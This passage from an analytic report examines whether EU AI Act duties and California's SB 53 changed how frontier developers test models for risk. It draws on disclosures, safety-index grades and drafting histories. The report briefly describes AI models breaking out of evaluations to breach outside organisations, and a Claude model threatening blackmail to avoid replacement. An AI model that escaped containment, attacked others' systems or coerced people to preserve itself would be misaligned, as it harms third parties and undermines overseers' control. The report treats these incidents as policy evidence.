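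- **Manipulation.** Google DeepMind added it to its safety framework in September 2025 and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for it with human participants. Its researchers had tested for persuasion in 2024, so the Code may have revived an existing interest. OpenAI went the other way. It had rated its models for persuasion until early 2025, dropped the category from its policy that April, signed the Code anyway, and disclosed no manipulation test for GPT-5.5.
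- **Human uplift trials.** The Code lists these among its examples of suitable methods. Anthropic ran one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before the EU duty, but none for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since GPT-5.

If the Code strongly influenced the leading developers, OpenAI would have been very unlikely to drop manipulation. But OpenAI may have sent the AI Office results that it did not publish, so this is stronger evidence against an effect on the testing developers disclose than against an effect on the testing they do.

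Among the developers with weak ties, xAI changed soonest. It published its first card with dangerous-capability results on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the Act's duties began. But Grok 4 had come out in July, so xAI had until 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. Journalists had also criticised xAI in July for not publishing a card, and xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of that month. The EU may have prompted the card, probably because xAI expected to need one for later models, but public embarrassment explains the timing about as well.

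Mistral's record did not change. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reports that the card for Mixtral, a Mistral model from late 2023, lists benchmark scores with minimal detail on safety testing. Mistral Large 3 came out four months after the EU duties began and still has an empty row. If Large 3 is below the threshold for systemic risk, a legal explanation predicts this, because no new duty required Mistral to test it.

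### Meta and xAI on each side of SB 53

SB 53 is a better test for Meta and xAI, because it applies to large developers whether or not they sign anything.

Meta disclosed far more about Muse Spark than about Llama 4. For Llama 4, it gave no risk rating and disclosed nothing on automated AI research. A year later, its report on Muse Spark ran to more than 50 pages, with a risk rating for each domain. Llama 4 came out before California's governor signed SB 53, so early preparation for the law doesn't distort the comparison.

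Meta's choice of test domains also suggests that it was responding to California's SB 53 rather than the EU's Code. In December 2025, METR listed only two domains in Meta's safety framework: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. By April 2026, Meta was also testing for loss of control, which SB 53 covers. It still disclosed no test for manipulation, which the Code specifies but SB 53 omits.

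But so would a company that was copying its rivals. OpenAI's policy leaves out manipulation too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been testing for misalignment well before Meta did. Meta had also reorganised its AI work under new leaders, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk afterwards. Muse Spark was also much more capable than Llama 4. The EU duty began between the two releases as well, so even if law caused the change, we can't tell from the dates which law it was. SB 53 probably contributed to Meta's longer report, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the main cause.

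xAI shows a gradual increase with no obvious break at the start of 2026. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 without a model card. Its card for Grok 4, that August, reported four benchmarks on biology and chemistry and two on cyber. By Grok 4.1, in November, it had added questions on genetic cloning and on reading scientific papers. Leaving out Grok 4.1 because of anticipation, the first model after the law is Grok 4.20, whose card, like those for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, covers more than Grok 4.1's did.

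xAI's largest step, from no card to a card, came in August 2025, before the governor had signed SB 53. The later growth could be part of the same trend, and it also coincides with much more capable models and repeated public criticism. SB 53 probably affected xAI's paperwork, since the company updated its framework just before the law took effect. The law may also explain why the card for Grok 4.5 mentions a threshold for biology. It is uncertain whether SB 53 led xAI to run any test it would otherwise have skipped.

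### What the index's grades add

Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its summer 2026 edition, Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+, while xAI's fell from a D to an F. The same new laws applied to both companies, so EU law and SB 53 don't quickly raise the overall safety grade of every developer they cover. They may still have affected testing, because risk assessment is only one of the six domains behind the overall grade.

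The table breaks down the two changes, with the letters converted to points on the Institute's scale.

| Domain | Meta | Change | xAI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D+ | +0.3 | D to D- | −0.3 |
| Current harms | D+ to D- | −0.6 | F to F | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to C- | +0.4 | D+ to D | −0.3 |
| Existential safety | F to F | 0 | F to F | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | D to D+ | +0.3 | D to F | −1.0 |
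| Information sharing | D- to D+ | +0.6 | C to D | −1.0 |

Governance and information sharing account for 2.0 of the 2.6 points that xAI lost. Meta's largest gain was also in information sharing, where one indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, while xAI did the reverse, so part of the contrast between their scores comes from whether they answered the survey.

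Using xAI's grade to judge SB 53 has a more basic problem. The Institute graded xAI on Grok 4 in the winter edition and Grok 4.1 in the summer edition, and both models came out before the law took effect. The risk assessment comparison therefore covers the legal change at Meta but mostly misses it at xAI.

The risk-assessment grades for all the developers go back one edition further. The Future of Life Institute gave its summer 2025 grades in early July, just before the EU duties began.

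| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Alibaba | – | D | F |

The EU duties began between the first two editions. Over that interval, the five American developers, which very likely had the duty, gained 0.66 points on average. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for which the duty was absent or doubtful, gained 1.15. The formula gives

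0.66 − 1.15 ≈ −0.5,

as if the EU duty had made testing worse. SB 53 took effect between the second and third editions. The five developers it probably covers lost 0.28 points, and the three Chinese developers lost 1.10, which gives

−0.28 − (−1.10) ≈ +0.8,

as if SB 53 had been a great success.

Neither result deserves much trust, because the graders seem to have changed their standards. DeepSeek and Alibaba both fell from D to F in 2026. In both editions the Institute had found no disclosed tests by either company on biological weapons, cyberattack or AI research, so a lack of disclosed tests can't explain the drop. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and not every reviewer grades every domain, so a few reviewers' opinions can change a company's grade.

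Comparing the two summer editions avoids the winter one, which seems to have been lenient. In that comparison, Z.ai and DeepSeek show no change, and the five American developers gain 0.38 on average. This fits a modest combined effect of the two laws. But nearly two-fifths of the gain comes from xAI, which had an F before it had published a card and so couldn't have fallen further. Anthropic stayed at C+. The four American developers that gained also have more capable models than the Chinese developers, which could explain their gains without any law.

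### Longer frameworks and weaker promises

A law can change what developers write without changing what they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that both the EU and California have rules about written safety frameworks. The EU's Code requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. Public frameworks are therefore likely to become fuller around these legal dates, especially California's, even if developers run no extra tests.

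Developers did publish fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. The timing makes law a likely cause of the documents. But the reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Even a long description of a company's thresholds can leave outsiders unable to tell which test result would stop a release.

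Over much the same period, four of these five companies weakened their promises to pause. In December 2025, METR had counted their policies among eight that set conditions for halting development. The reviewers found that Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

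SB 53 may have contributed to this by making promises riskier, and Anthropic's new policy took effect less than eight weeks after the law did. But OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its requirements to competitors' conduct in April 2025, before SB 53 was law. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires a company to pause when its rivals don't, so the laws did not prevent the retreat either. Competition is the simpler explanation, and some of the companies gave it themselves.

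A developer can weaken its promises to pause without testing less. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 extensively after changing its policy, though the change reduced the consequences of a bad result. In early 2026, the number of pages in safety documents rose and the number of commitments to stop fell, but neither count measures how much testing took place.

### Why August 2026 is a poor test date

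On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. This looks like an ideal date to check, because developers who had ignored a duty that carried no penalties might comply once they could be fined.

The law's effect is harder to isolate here because three weeks earlier, in mid-July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European business association that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during evaluations.

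Both companies then changed how they train and test. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and strengthened its controls. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Even without EU law, both had obvious reasons to make these changes, since their own systems had attacked other people's computers and they needed to stop it from happening again.

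A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore overstate or understate the effect of EU enforcement. OpenAI's stronger controls would make enforcement look more effective than it was, while the drop in Anthropic's external cyber evaluations just after fines became possible could suggest that enforcement reduces testing. Subtracting the change at other developers doesn't help, because the incidents affected OpenAI and Anthropic far more than DeepSeek or Mistral.

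The legal pressure may not have risen sharply that day either. Developers had known the date for two years. The pressure also depended on how likely they thought a fine was, and there were reasons to doubt that one would come. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement. A Commission official said the regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. President Trump had also threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google under a different law.

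Comparing risk areas can still help separate the law's effect from that of the July incidents. Those incidents gave developers a reason to test for cyberattack and loss of control, but hardly any reason to test for manipulation. When enforcement began, the Commission again named harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If OpenAI resumed its disclosed tests of persuasion after August 2026, EU enforcement would be a much better explanation than the Hugging Face attack. More cyber testing at OpenAI would be almost no evidence of the law's effect, because the July incidents could also explain it.

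A date one year later, in 2027, will give a clearer test of the law's effect. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that only then can the AI Office start enforcing the rules for models that were already on the market. This applies to Llama 3.1, and to Mistral's large model of November 2024 if its training passed the EU threshold. By 2027, neither company will have much commercial reason to run new tests on a model that old, so if Meta or Mistral publishes new tests, the EU deadline will be the most likely cause. If they publish nothing, they may still have reported to the AI Office in private, or withdrawn the models from sale while downloaded copies stay in use.

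## Looking for the law's effect inside one developer

Meta's testing changed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, but its managers, its models and the laws on two continents changed too, so it is hard to isolate the law's effect. Comparing how one developer behaves in different markets at the same time avoids this problem. If Google sells a model both in the EU, where the law requires tests, and in countries where no law does, then its staff, money, ties to the AI safety community and the model's capabilities are the same in every market. A difference in how Google treats these markets would be better evidence of the law's effect than any difference between Google and Mistral.

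The trouble is spillover. One round of tests normally serves every market, so the strictest rule can determine the tests everywhere. As a formula,

tests behind the model in the EU − tests behind the same model elsewhere = 0.

The answer is zero whether EU law caused all of those tests or none of them, so an observer has to look instead at what a developer can vary by market: whether it offers the model, which safeguards it adds, and what it publishes or sends to a regulator.

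### The argument that EU rules spread

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the fullest account of how European AI rules might reach other markets. It builds on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's idea of a "Brussels Effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because doing so is profitable. It covers the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no duties for general-purpose models, so its argument needs some adapting.

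A company facing a strict new EU rule first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a separate version for other countries. It prefers a single version if

revenue outside the EU from the compliant version − extra cost of complying there > revenue from a separate version − cost of complying with local rules − cost of keeping two versions.

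A test doesn't change the model, so revenue is the same on both sides of the inequality. A test also costs no more if the model gains ten million users in India. The inequality therefore holds whenever a second version costs anything, and frontier risk testing should spread very easily once a developer has decided to do it for Europe.

Safeguards are different, because a developer can switch them off outside the EU. Suppose a developer earns 100 million euros outside the EU, and a strict filter would cost it 3 million there in lost customers and 1 million in computing. If separate settings for Europe cost 1 million, the developer earns 99 million by switching the filter off elsewhere and 96 million by leaving it on. These figures are invented, but Siegmann and Anderljung give a real case from another industry. After Europe's rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update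 to restrict Autopilot there but not elsewhere. They call this a late fork, because the versions separate near the end of production. An early fork, such as training on different data, costs much more to maintain.

Separating users can also be hard, even when the change is simple. For example, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for everyone, although the American order barred only foreign nationals.

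### Which conditions hold for testing

The argument holds only if five conditions are met. The table applies them to frontier risk testing by the American developers and by Chinese developers that release their weights.

| Condition | American developers | Chinese developers with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The EU market is large, and a few international firms serve it | Yes | Partly |
| The EU rule is stricter than rules elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if the duty applies |
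| The regulator is competent and can enforce the rule | Doubtful before August 2026 | Doubtful |
| Firms and customers don't leave because of the rule | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Separate versions cost more than one | Yes for tests, often not for filters or documents | The same |

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, which is a lot for a large company to give up. They also think a few big firms can more easily agree to apply a rule everywhere, because then none loses out to the others. Google and Facebook did this with the EU's code on illegal hate speech. The AI Code's signatories could coordinate in this way through their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, according to the European Commission.

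The EU rule can formally meet the condition on strictness and still not change what developers do. Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already ran a test, the rule adds nothing, in Europe or elsewhere. Its spread beyond Europe therefore matters most for Meta and xAI, and for the risk areas that the leading developers had neglected.

Enforcement was the weakest point when the developers tested the models in the record. Without it, a firm can ignore the rule even inside the EU, and the rule then has no effect there that could spread elsewhere. Fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took time to accumulate. Siegmann and Anderljung report an estimated 91 fines in its first year and 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021. The absence of AI Act fines in the first four months of enforcement is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

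The GDPR also shows that a rule can spread widely but not everywhere. In a study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the European right to have their data erased and the European right to move it to another service.

Their forecast for China is now out of date. They thought EU rules were less likely to reach Chinese companies, because the dominant ones mostly operated only in China or sold separate products abroad, as ByteDance does with TikTok. DeepSeek and Z.ai now publish the same weights worldwide. Foreign customers also matter more to Chinese developers, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Chinese users pay little for text chatbots, so demand from abroad now drives the developers' growth.

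This gives the EU more influence over them than it had in 2022, though the conference reports don't give Europe's share of the revenue. DeepSeek is probably the hardest to influence. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so losing European customers might not hurt it much.

### Models held back from Europe

A developer that finds an EU rule too burdensome can keep a model out of Europe or launch it there later. Such delays are easy to see, but the best-known ones were about privacy. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it hadn't received enough information. This shows that EU law can delay a launch, but it isn't evidence about whether the law affects testing for risks such as biological weapons or loss of control.

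Meta's Llama models are a more relevant case. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. The main dispute was again over personal data, this time its use for training. When Llama 3.2 came out that September, the licence for its vision models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

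Meta still did some frontier risk testing on these models, which it wouldn't license to European developers. As part of its work on chemical and biological weapons, it reported checking whether the ability to read images had made the models more capable in science, and judged this unlikely. This slightly weakens the idea that Meta tests only to get into the European market. It isn't stronger evidence because the tests were light and built on earlier ones for Llama 3.1, which Meta did offer in the EU, and because the EU duty to test was still almost a year away.

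The EU duty hadn't yet begun for any Llama model, so its absence can't explain why Meta's account of its tests was less detailed for Llama 4. An observer could wrongly conclude that it does, because Llama 4's licence had the same exclusion.

A staggered launch after August 2025 would be more useful evidence. If a developer released a model in the United States, then published a new manipulation test just before releasing the same model in Europe, EU law would be the most likely reason. The developer's staff and its ties to the AI safety community would be the same, and only a few weeks would have passed.

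Comparing two models from one developer is riskier, because they may need different tests for reasons unrelated to law. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had fine-tuned gpt-oss, whose weights are public, on biological and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI says it didn't do this with GPT-5.5 because it keeps that model's weights private, so attackers can't retrain it freely. GPT-5.5 is far more capable and almost certainly falls under the EU duty, so legal exposure poorly explains why gpt-oss got the extra test.

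### Chinese services and open weights

DeepSeek and Z.ai each run a service in China that has to pass the filing test, and both publish weights that people elsewhere can download. If they made separate versions for the two purposes, the downloaded models would show no sign of Chinese content rules.

DeepSeek's R1 showed signs of Chinese rules. When people ran it on their own computers in early 2025, outside DeepSeek's app, it still avoided some politically sensitive questions. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained the model to remove this behaviour. DeepSeek's app also sometimes deleted an answer after the model had started writing it. This deletion was a late fork, as described for Tesla, and affected only the app, while the trained-in refusals affected everyone who used the original model. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Chinese rules were generally unlikely to spread, since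 many companies already made separate products for China, but said Chinese exports might carry them abroad.

DeepSeek also allows a comparison between two risks handled by the same staff, with the same budget and model. Chinese law closely covers political content, but the filing test doesn't directly cover biological weapons. DeepSeek's refusals on politics are visible in its weights, while the company has disclosed no test of whether V4 would help someone make a weapon. We would expect this difference if law directs much of DeepSeek's safety work.

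The comparison is limited evidence because DeepSeek would probably avoid political trouble at home even without a formal test, and it may test for weapons risks in private. But the comparison does rule out the excuse that DeepSeek lacks the skill or money to shape what its models do with dangerous requests.

### Reports that only a regulator sees

A developer can vary its documents from state to state more easily than its tests, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California. Anthropic may have written it for that state alone, but it also answered with a link to the framework when the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping very advanced AI safe. None of this shows that Anthropic runs different tests for California.

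In Europe, the most detailed documents are the confidential model reports that signatories of the Code's safety chapter send to the AI Office. Each report covers the tests, their results and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model's release, and only some reports need a public summary.

EU law can therefore lead a developer to test more without publishing more. Suppose a developer tests in three risk areas and reports all three publicly. Because of the Code, it then tests in two more areas but reports those only to the AI Office. The law has added two areas of testing, but the public record shows no change. California's SB 53 tends to distort the record the other way, because it brings existing tests into public view and can make them look new. Someone who relies on public documents will probably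 overestimate the effect of California's law and underestimate that of the EU's.

Few of the promised summaries are easy to find. The European Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories and links to the three chapters, but has no model reports or summaries of them. When the Future of Life Institute asked about outside testing and safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed to system cards, model cards and their own policies. These documents may share a lot of material with the reports to the AI Office, but outsiders can't check how much.

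Google DeepMind said in one of its answers that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. The model card, which is a summary, didn't mention them. The company said that its full reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, give more detail. The omission may be harmless, but a regulator would want to know whether a company tested the exact model it released.

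Confidentiality by itself is no sign of evasion, since publishing exactly how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much tougher outside scrutiny of AI companies, accept that the public may get a shortened or redacted audit report while boards, and in some cases regulators, get the full one. The AI Office could still reveal which of the Code's four risks each signatory had tested for without giving any results, which would fill a large gap in the record.

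### What developers say moves them

The Institute's 2026 survey mostly asked companies what they do, not why, so their reasons have to be inferred from other answers. Z.ai's answers were the most useful. Its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers and controlling the live service. This work would help a company pass the filing test, but any firm with a popular chatbot would want it too. Z.ai says it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but hasn't published it because the field is fast-changing and uncertain.

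Two other survey answers suggest that Z.ai has a written policy of telling a regulator, but not the public, if tests show an unacceptable risk, and that it fine-tuned its model before release to test for deceptive or autonomous behaviour. No filing rule requires that fine-tuning. The answer about it gives no method or result, so it isn't enough to fill a cell in the record, but it counts against the view that Z.ai does only what the law requires.

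The Future of Life Institute nevertheless urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", and described leaving the matter entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". This criticism concerns their plans for very advanced AI more than their current tests. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, it also relies on public evidence, because neither answered the survey. The institute credits Z.ai with some proactive safety research in the same report, so "complete" is probably too strong for Z.ai.

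The law's influence on Meta shows most clearly in the wording of the company's answers. Meta said it was developing ways for staff to report breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 uses almost the same phrase in its protections for employees, so the law very probably shaped Meta's reporting channels. Meta describes its outside testing without such legal phrasing and gives no reason for hiring the testers.

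The Shanghai interviews support the harsher view of the Chinese developers. Graylin concluded that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Weapons got comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome.

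Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought Chinese ideas about safety had broadened considerably in a year. His evidence came mainly from research institutes, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. Both accounts can be true, since an institute can take up frontier risks while companies wait for a rule. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings would automatically affect a regulator's decision.

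### How far to trust these reasons

Companies have reasons to misstate their motives, and those reasons differ by country. A Chinese company gains from appearing obedient, so it may exaggerate how much of its testing it does because of the rules. An American company that opposes new laws gains from presenting its tests as voluntary. Taking both at their word would make law look more important in China, and less important in the United States, than it is.

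The people Graylin met were unnamed and often spoke in private, so they had less need to protect a company's image. But several argued that American limits on advanced chips harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. That may be true, but anyone who wants more chips has a reason to say it. A shortage of computing power is also a second possible explanation for thin testing, separate from Chinese law.

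Company leaders may also not know what their government is planning. Leaders in Shanghai said they had faced no official pressure to stop releasing model weights, although the press was already reporting that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models. Three months later, two ministries proposed such limits. The leaders may have described their own experience truthfully, but their answers were poor evidence of the rules they would soon face.

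Statements from American companies need checking as well. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation, and it called stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice.

Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests and published no safety framework. Those answers are probably true, because the admissions reflect badly on the company and it gained nothing by making them. Observers can also check the claim that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance. If it is right, a binding Chinese rule on loss of control should soon lead DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai to test for it, even if nothing else about the companies changes.

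Internal records would be better evidence than any interview. Brundage and colleagues propose auditors who could read a company's governance records and interview its staff. These auditors would verify safety claims, but the same records could show whether a company ordered a test after advice from its lawyers, a warning from its researchers or a rival's release.

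## Crediting laws that the safety community helped to write

Suppose an auditor found that Meta began testing for loss of control because its lawyers said SB 53 required it. This would establish the law's role in the decision, but not how much the safety community contributed, because AI safety groups campaigned for SB 53 and it might not have passed without them.

Law and community ties are rival explanations only if the law arose independently of the community. If the community shaped the law, it is also indirectly responsible for some of the testing that developers do to comply. This indirect influence extends to developers with few ties of their own. Comparing Meta with Anthropic can't detect it, because both companies face the same law and the comparison shows only the effect of differences in their own ties.

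### Total and direct effects

The safety community's total effect on testing is how much testing would differ if the community didn't exist, including any difference caused by different laws. Its direct effect excludes that part.

In this invented example, the numbers are the risk areas that one developer tests.

| | No law | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No safety community | 1 | 3 |
| Safety community | 2 | 4 |

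The law adds two areas in either row, and the community adds one in either column. An observer who holds law constant compares numbers within a column, and so credits the community with one area. But if the law would not exist without the community, the right comparison is between 4 and 1. The community's total effect is then three areas, and holding law constant leaves out the two that come through the law.

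If the law would have passed anyway, the comparison is between 4 and 3, and the total effect is only one area. Most real cases probably lie in between, with the community making a law more likely. Let p₁ be the probability of the law with the community and p₀ the probability without it. With the numbers above,

total effect = direct effect + (p₁ − p₀) × effect of law.

If the community raises the probability from 40% (p₀) to 90% (p₁), its total effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 areas on average. Nobody can measure p₀ for a real law, but the formula makes the assumptions visible. For example, someone who gives the law all the credit for compliance is assuming that p₁ and p₀ are equal.

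The community can also change what a law requires without making it more likely to pass. Suppose the law would have passed anyway but would have added one area of testing instead of two. The developer would have tested two areas without the community and four with it, so the community's total effect is again two.

In the case where the law depends entirely on the community, the law explains two of the three areas by which testing rose, and the community explains all three. The two figures overlap, so adding them or presenting them as shares of a whole would be a mistake.

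### Grading the evidence of influence

The strongest evidence that the safety community shaped a law is that a named member wrote the text or a named group from the community promoted it. A documented link between the community and the drafters, such as a meeting or a shared project, is weaker evidence. Similar wording alone is the weakest, because two groups of drafters can work from the same source or reach the same idea separately.

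An observer should classify people by what they did before they worked on the law. Otherwise, helping to write a law on catastrophic risk would itself make someone a member of the safety community, and every such law would originate in that community by definition.

### Who wrote the EU Code

EU legislators adopted the AI Act, which requires developers to test the most capable models, before work on the Code began. The community's influence on the Code therefore affects what developers must test for and how thoroughly, not whether they must test.

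The title page of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names three chairs and six vice-chairs. One chair, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, clearly belonged to the safety community before he worked on the code. The UK government had appointed him to lead an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Another chair, Marietje Schaake, is a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

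At least one prominent member of the community helped to lead the drafting, but the drafters could not write whatever they liked. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small businesses, rightsholders and AI safety experts. According to the Commission, developers also had their own workshops with the chairs to inform each round of drafting. The Commission chose the chairs, and the code needed endorsement from both the Commission and the member states.

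Part of the Code's design probably comes from the safety community by way of company safety policies. METR says that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. These policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. The Code has a close equivalent, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

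METR's comparison shows how similar the texts are, but not who copied whom. Several of the policies it quotes are recent versions, which companies could have revised after reading the Code. The order of events still suggests that the Code borrowed from the companies. Every policy that METR studied in August 2024 already had capability thresholds, and the Commission published the first draft of the Code only that November (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Stelling and colleagues also found company precedents for most of the measures in the third draft.

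If the Code drew on Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier practices and then led xAI to test, those practices are partly responsible for xAI's tests. A record of xAI's own ties to the safety community would not show this influence.

### Who promoted SB 53

In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill by promoting it and working with the legislator who introduces it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also co-sponsored SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The third co-sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023.

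SB 53's registered supporters included Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which all work on catastrophic risk. But trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California also registered support. So did the Future of Life Institute, whose grades supply much of the evidence on testing.

SB 1047 would have affected testing much more directly. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

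He then commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of the three is mainly known for work on catastrophic AI risk. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and lawmakers used some of its recommendations in SB 53.

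The committee says that SB 53 also draws on SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act. Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of the California report, was also a vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the text. Europe and California therefore don't count as two governments that reached the same view independently.

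Industry then got the bill narrowed. Lawmakers dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, changes that the committee attributes to opposition concerns. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who reports a problem has less protection under SB 53 than an employee who works on the same risks.

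Anthropic is hard to classify because it is both a developer and close to the safety community. It supported SB 53, writing that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. If that is right, SB 53 may keep Anthropic from testing less and lead xAI to test more. A cynic could add that Anthropic benefits because the law burdens its rivals more. Either way, one developer's ties to the safety community may affect another developer's testing through the law.

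Testing also helped to make the case for SB 53. In its account of the risks, the committee describes one test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, and another in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. These results came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents. So if the law leads Meta or xAI to test, the earlier tests at OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the reason.

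### Foreign models and Chinese safety researchers

The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai endorsed, show the clearest sign of foreign influence on Chinese rules and pledges. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that their language is similar to that of the pledges companies had made in Seoul that May. Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledges, which is one way the wording could have reached China. But those pledges were partly the work of governments, since the UK and South Korean governments secured them together.

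The origins of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 are less clear. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the cyberspace regulator guided the work and that two bodies under it, including the standards committee TC260, published the framework. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. Sheehan and Singer think that the document mainly addresses Chinese officials and companies, so its passages on weapons and loss of control are less likely to be there only to impress foreigners. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that TC260 had produced a version 3.0.

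Some of the ideas in these frameworks originated in China. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) date concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the advisory body behind them and later signed international statements on extreme AI risks. For this question, people like Xue belong to the safety community, so their influence on a Chinese rule would count as the community's even if no foreigner took part.

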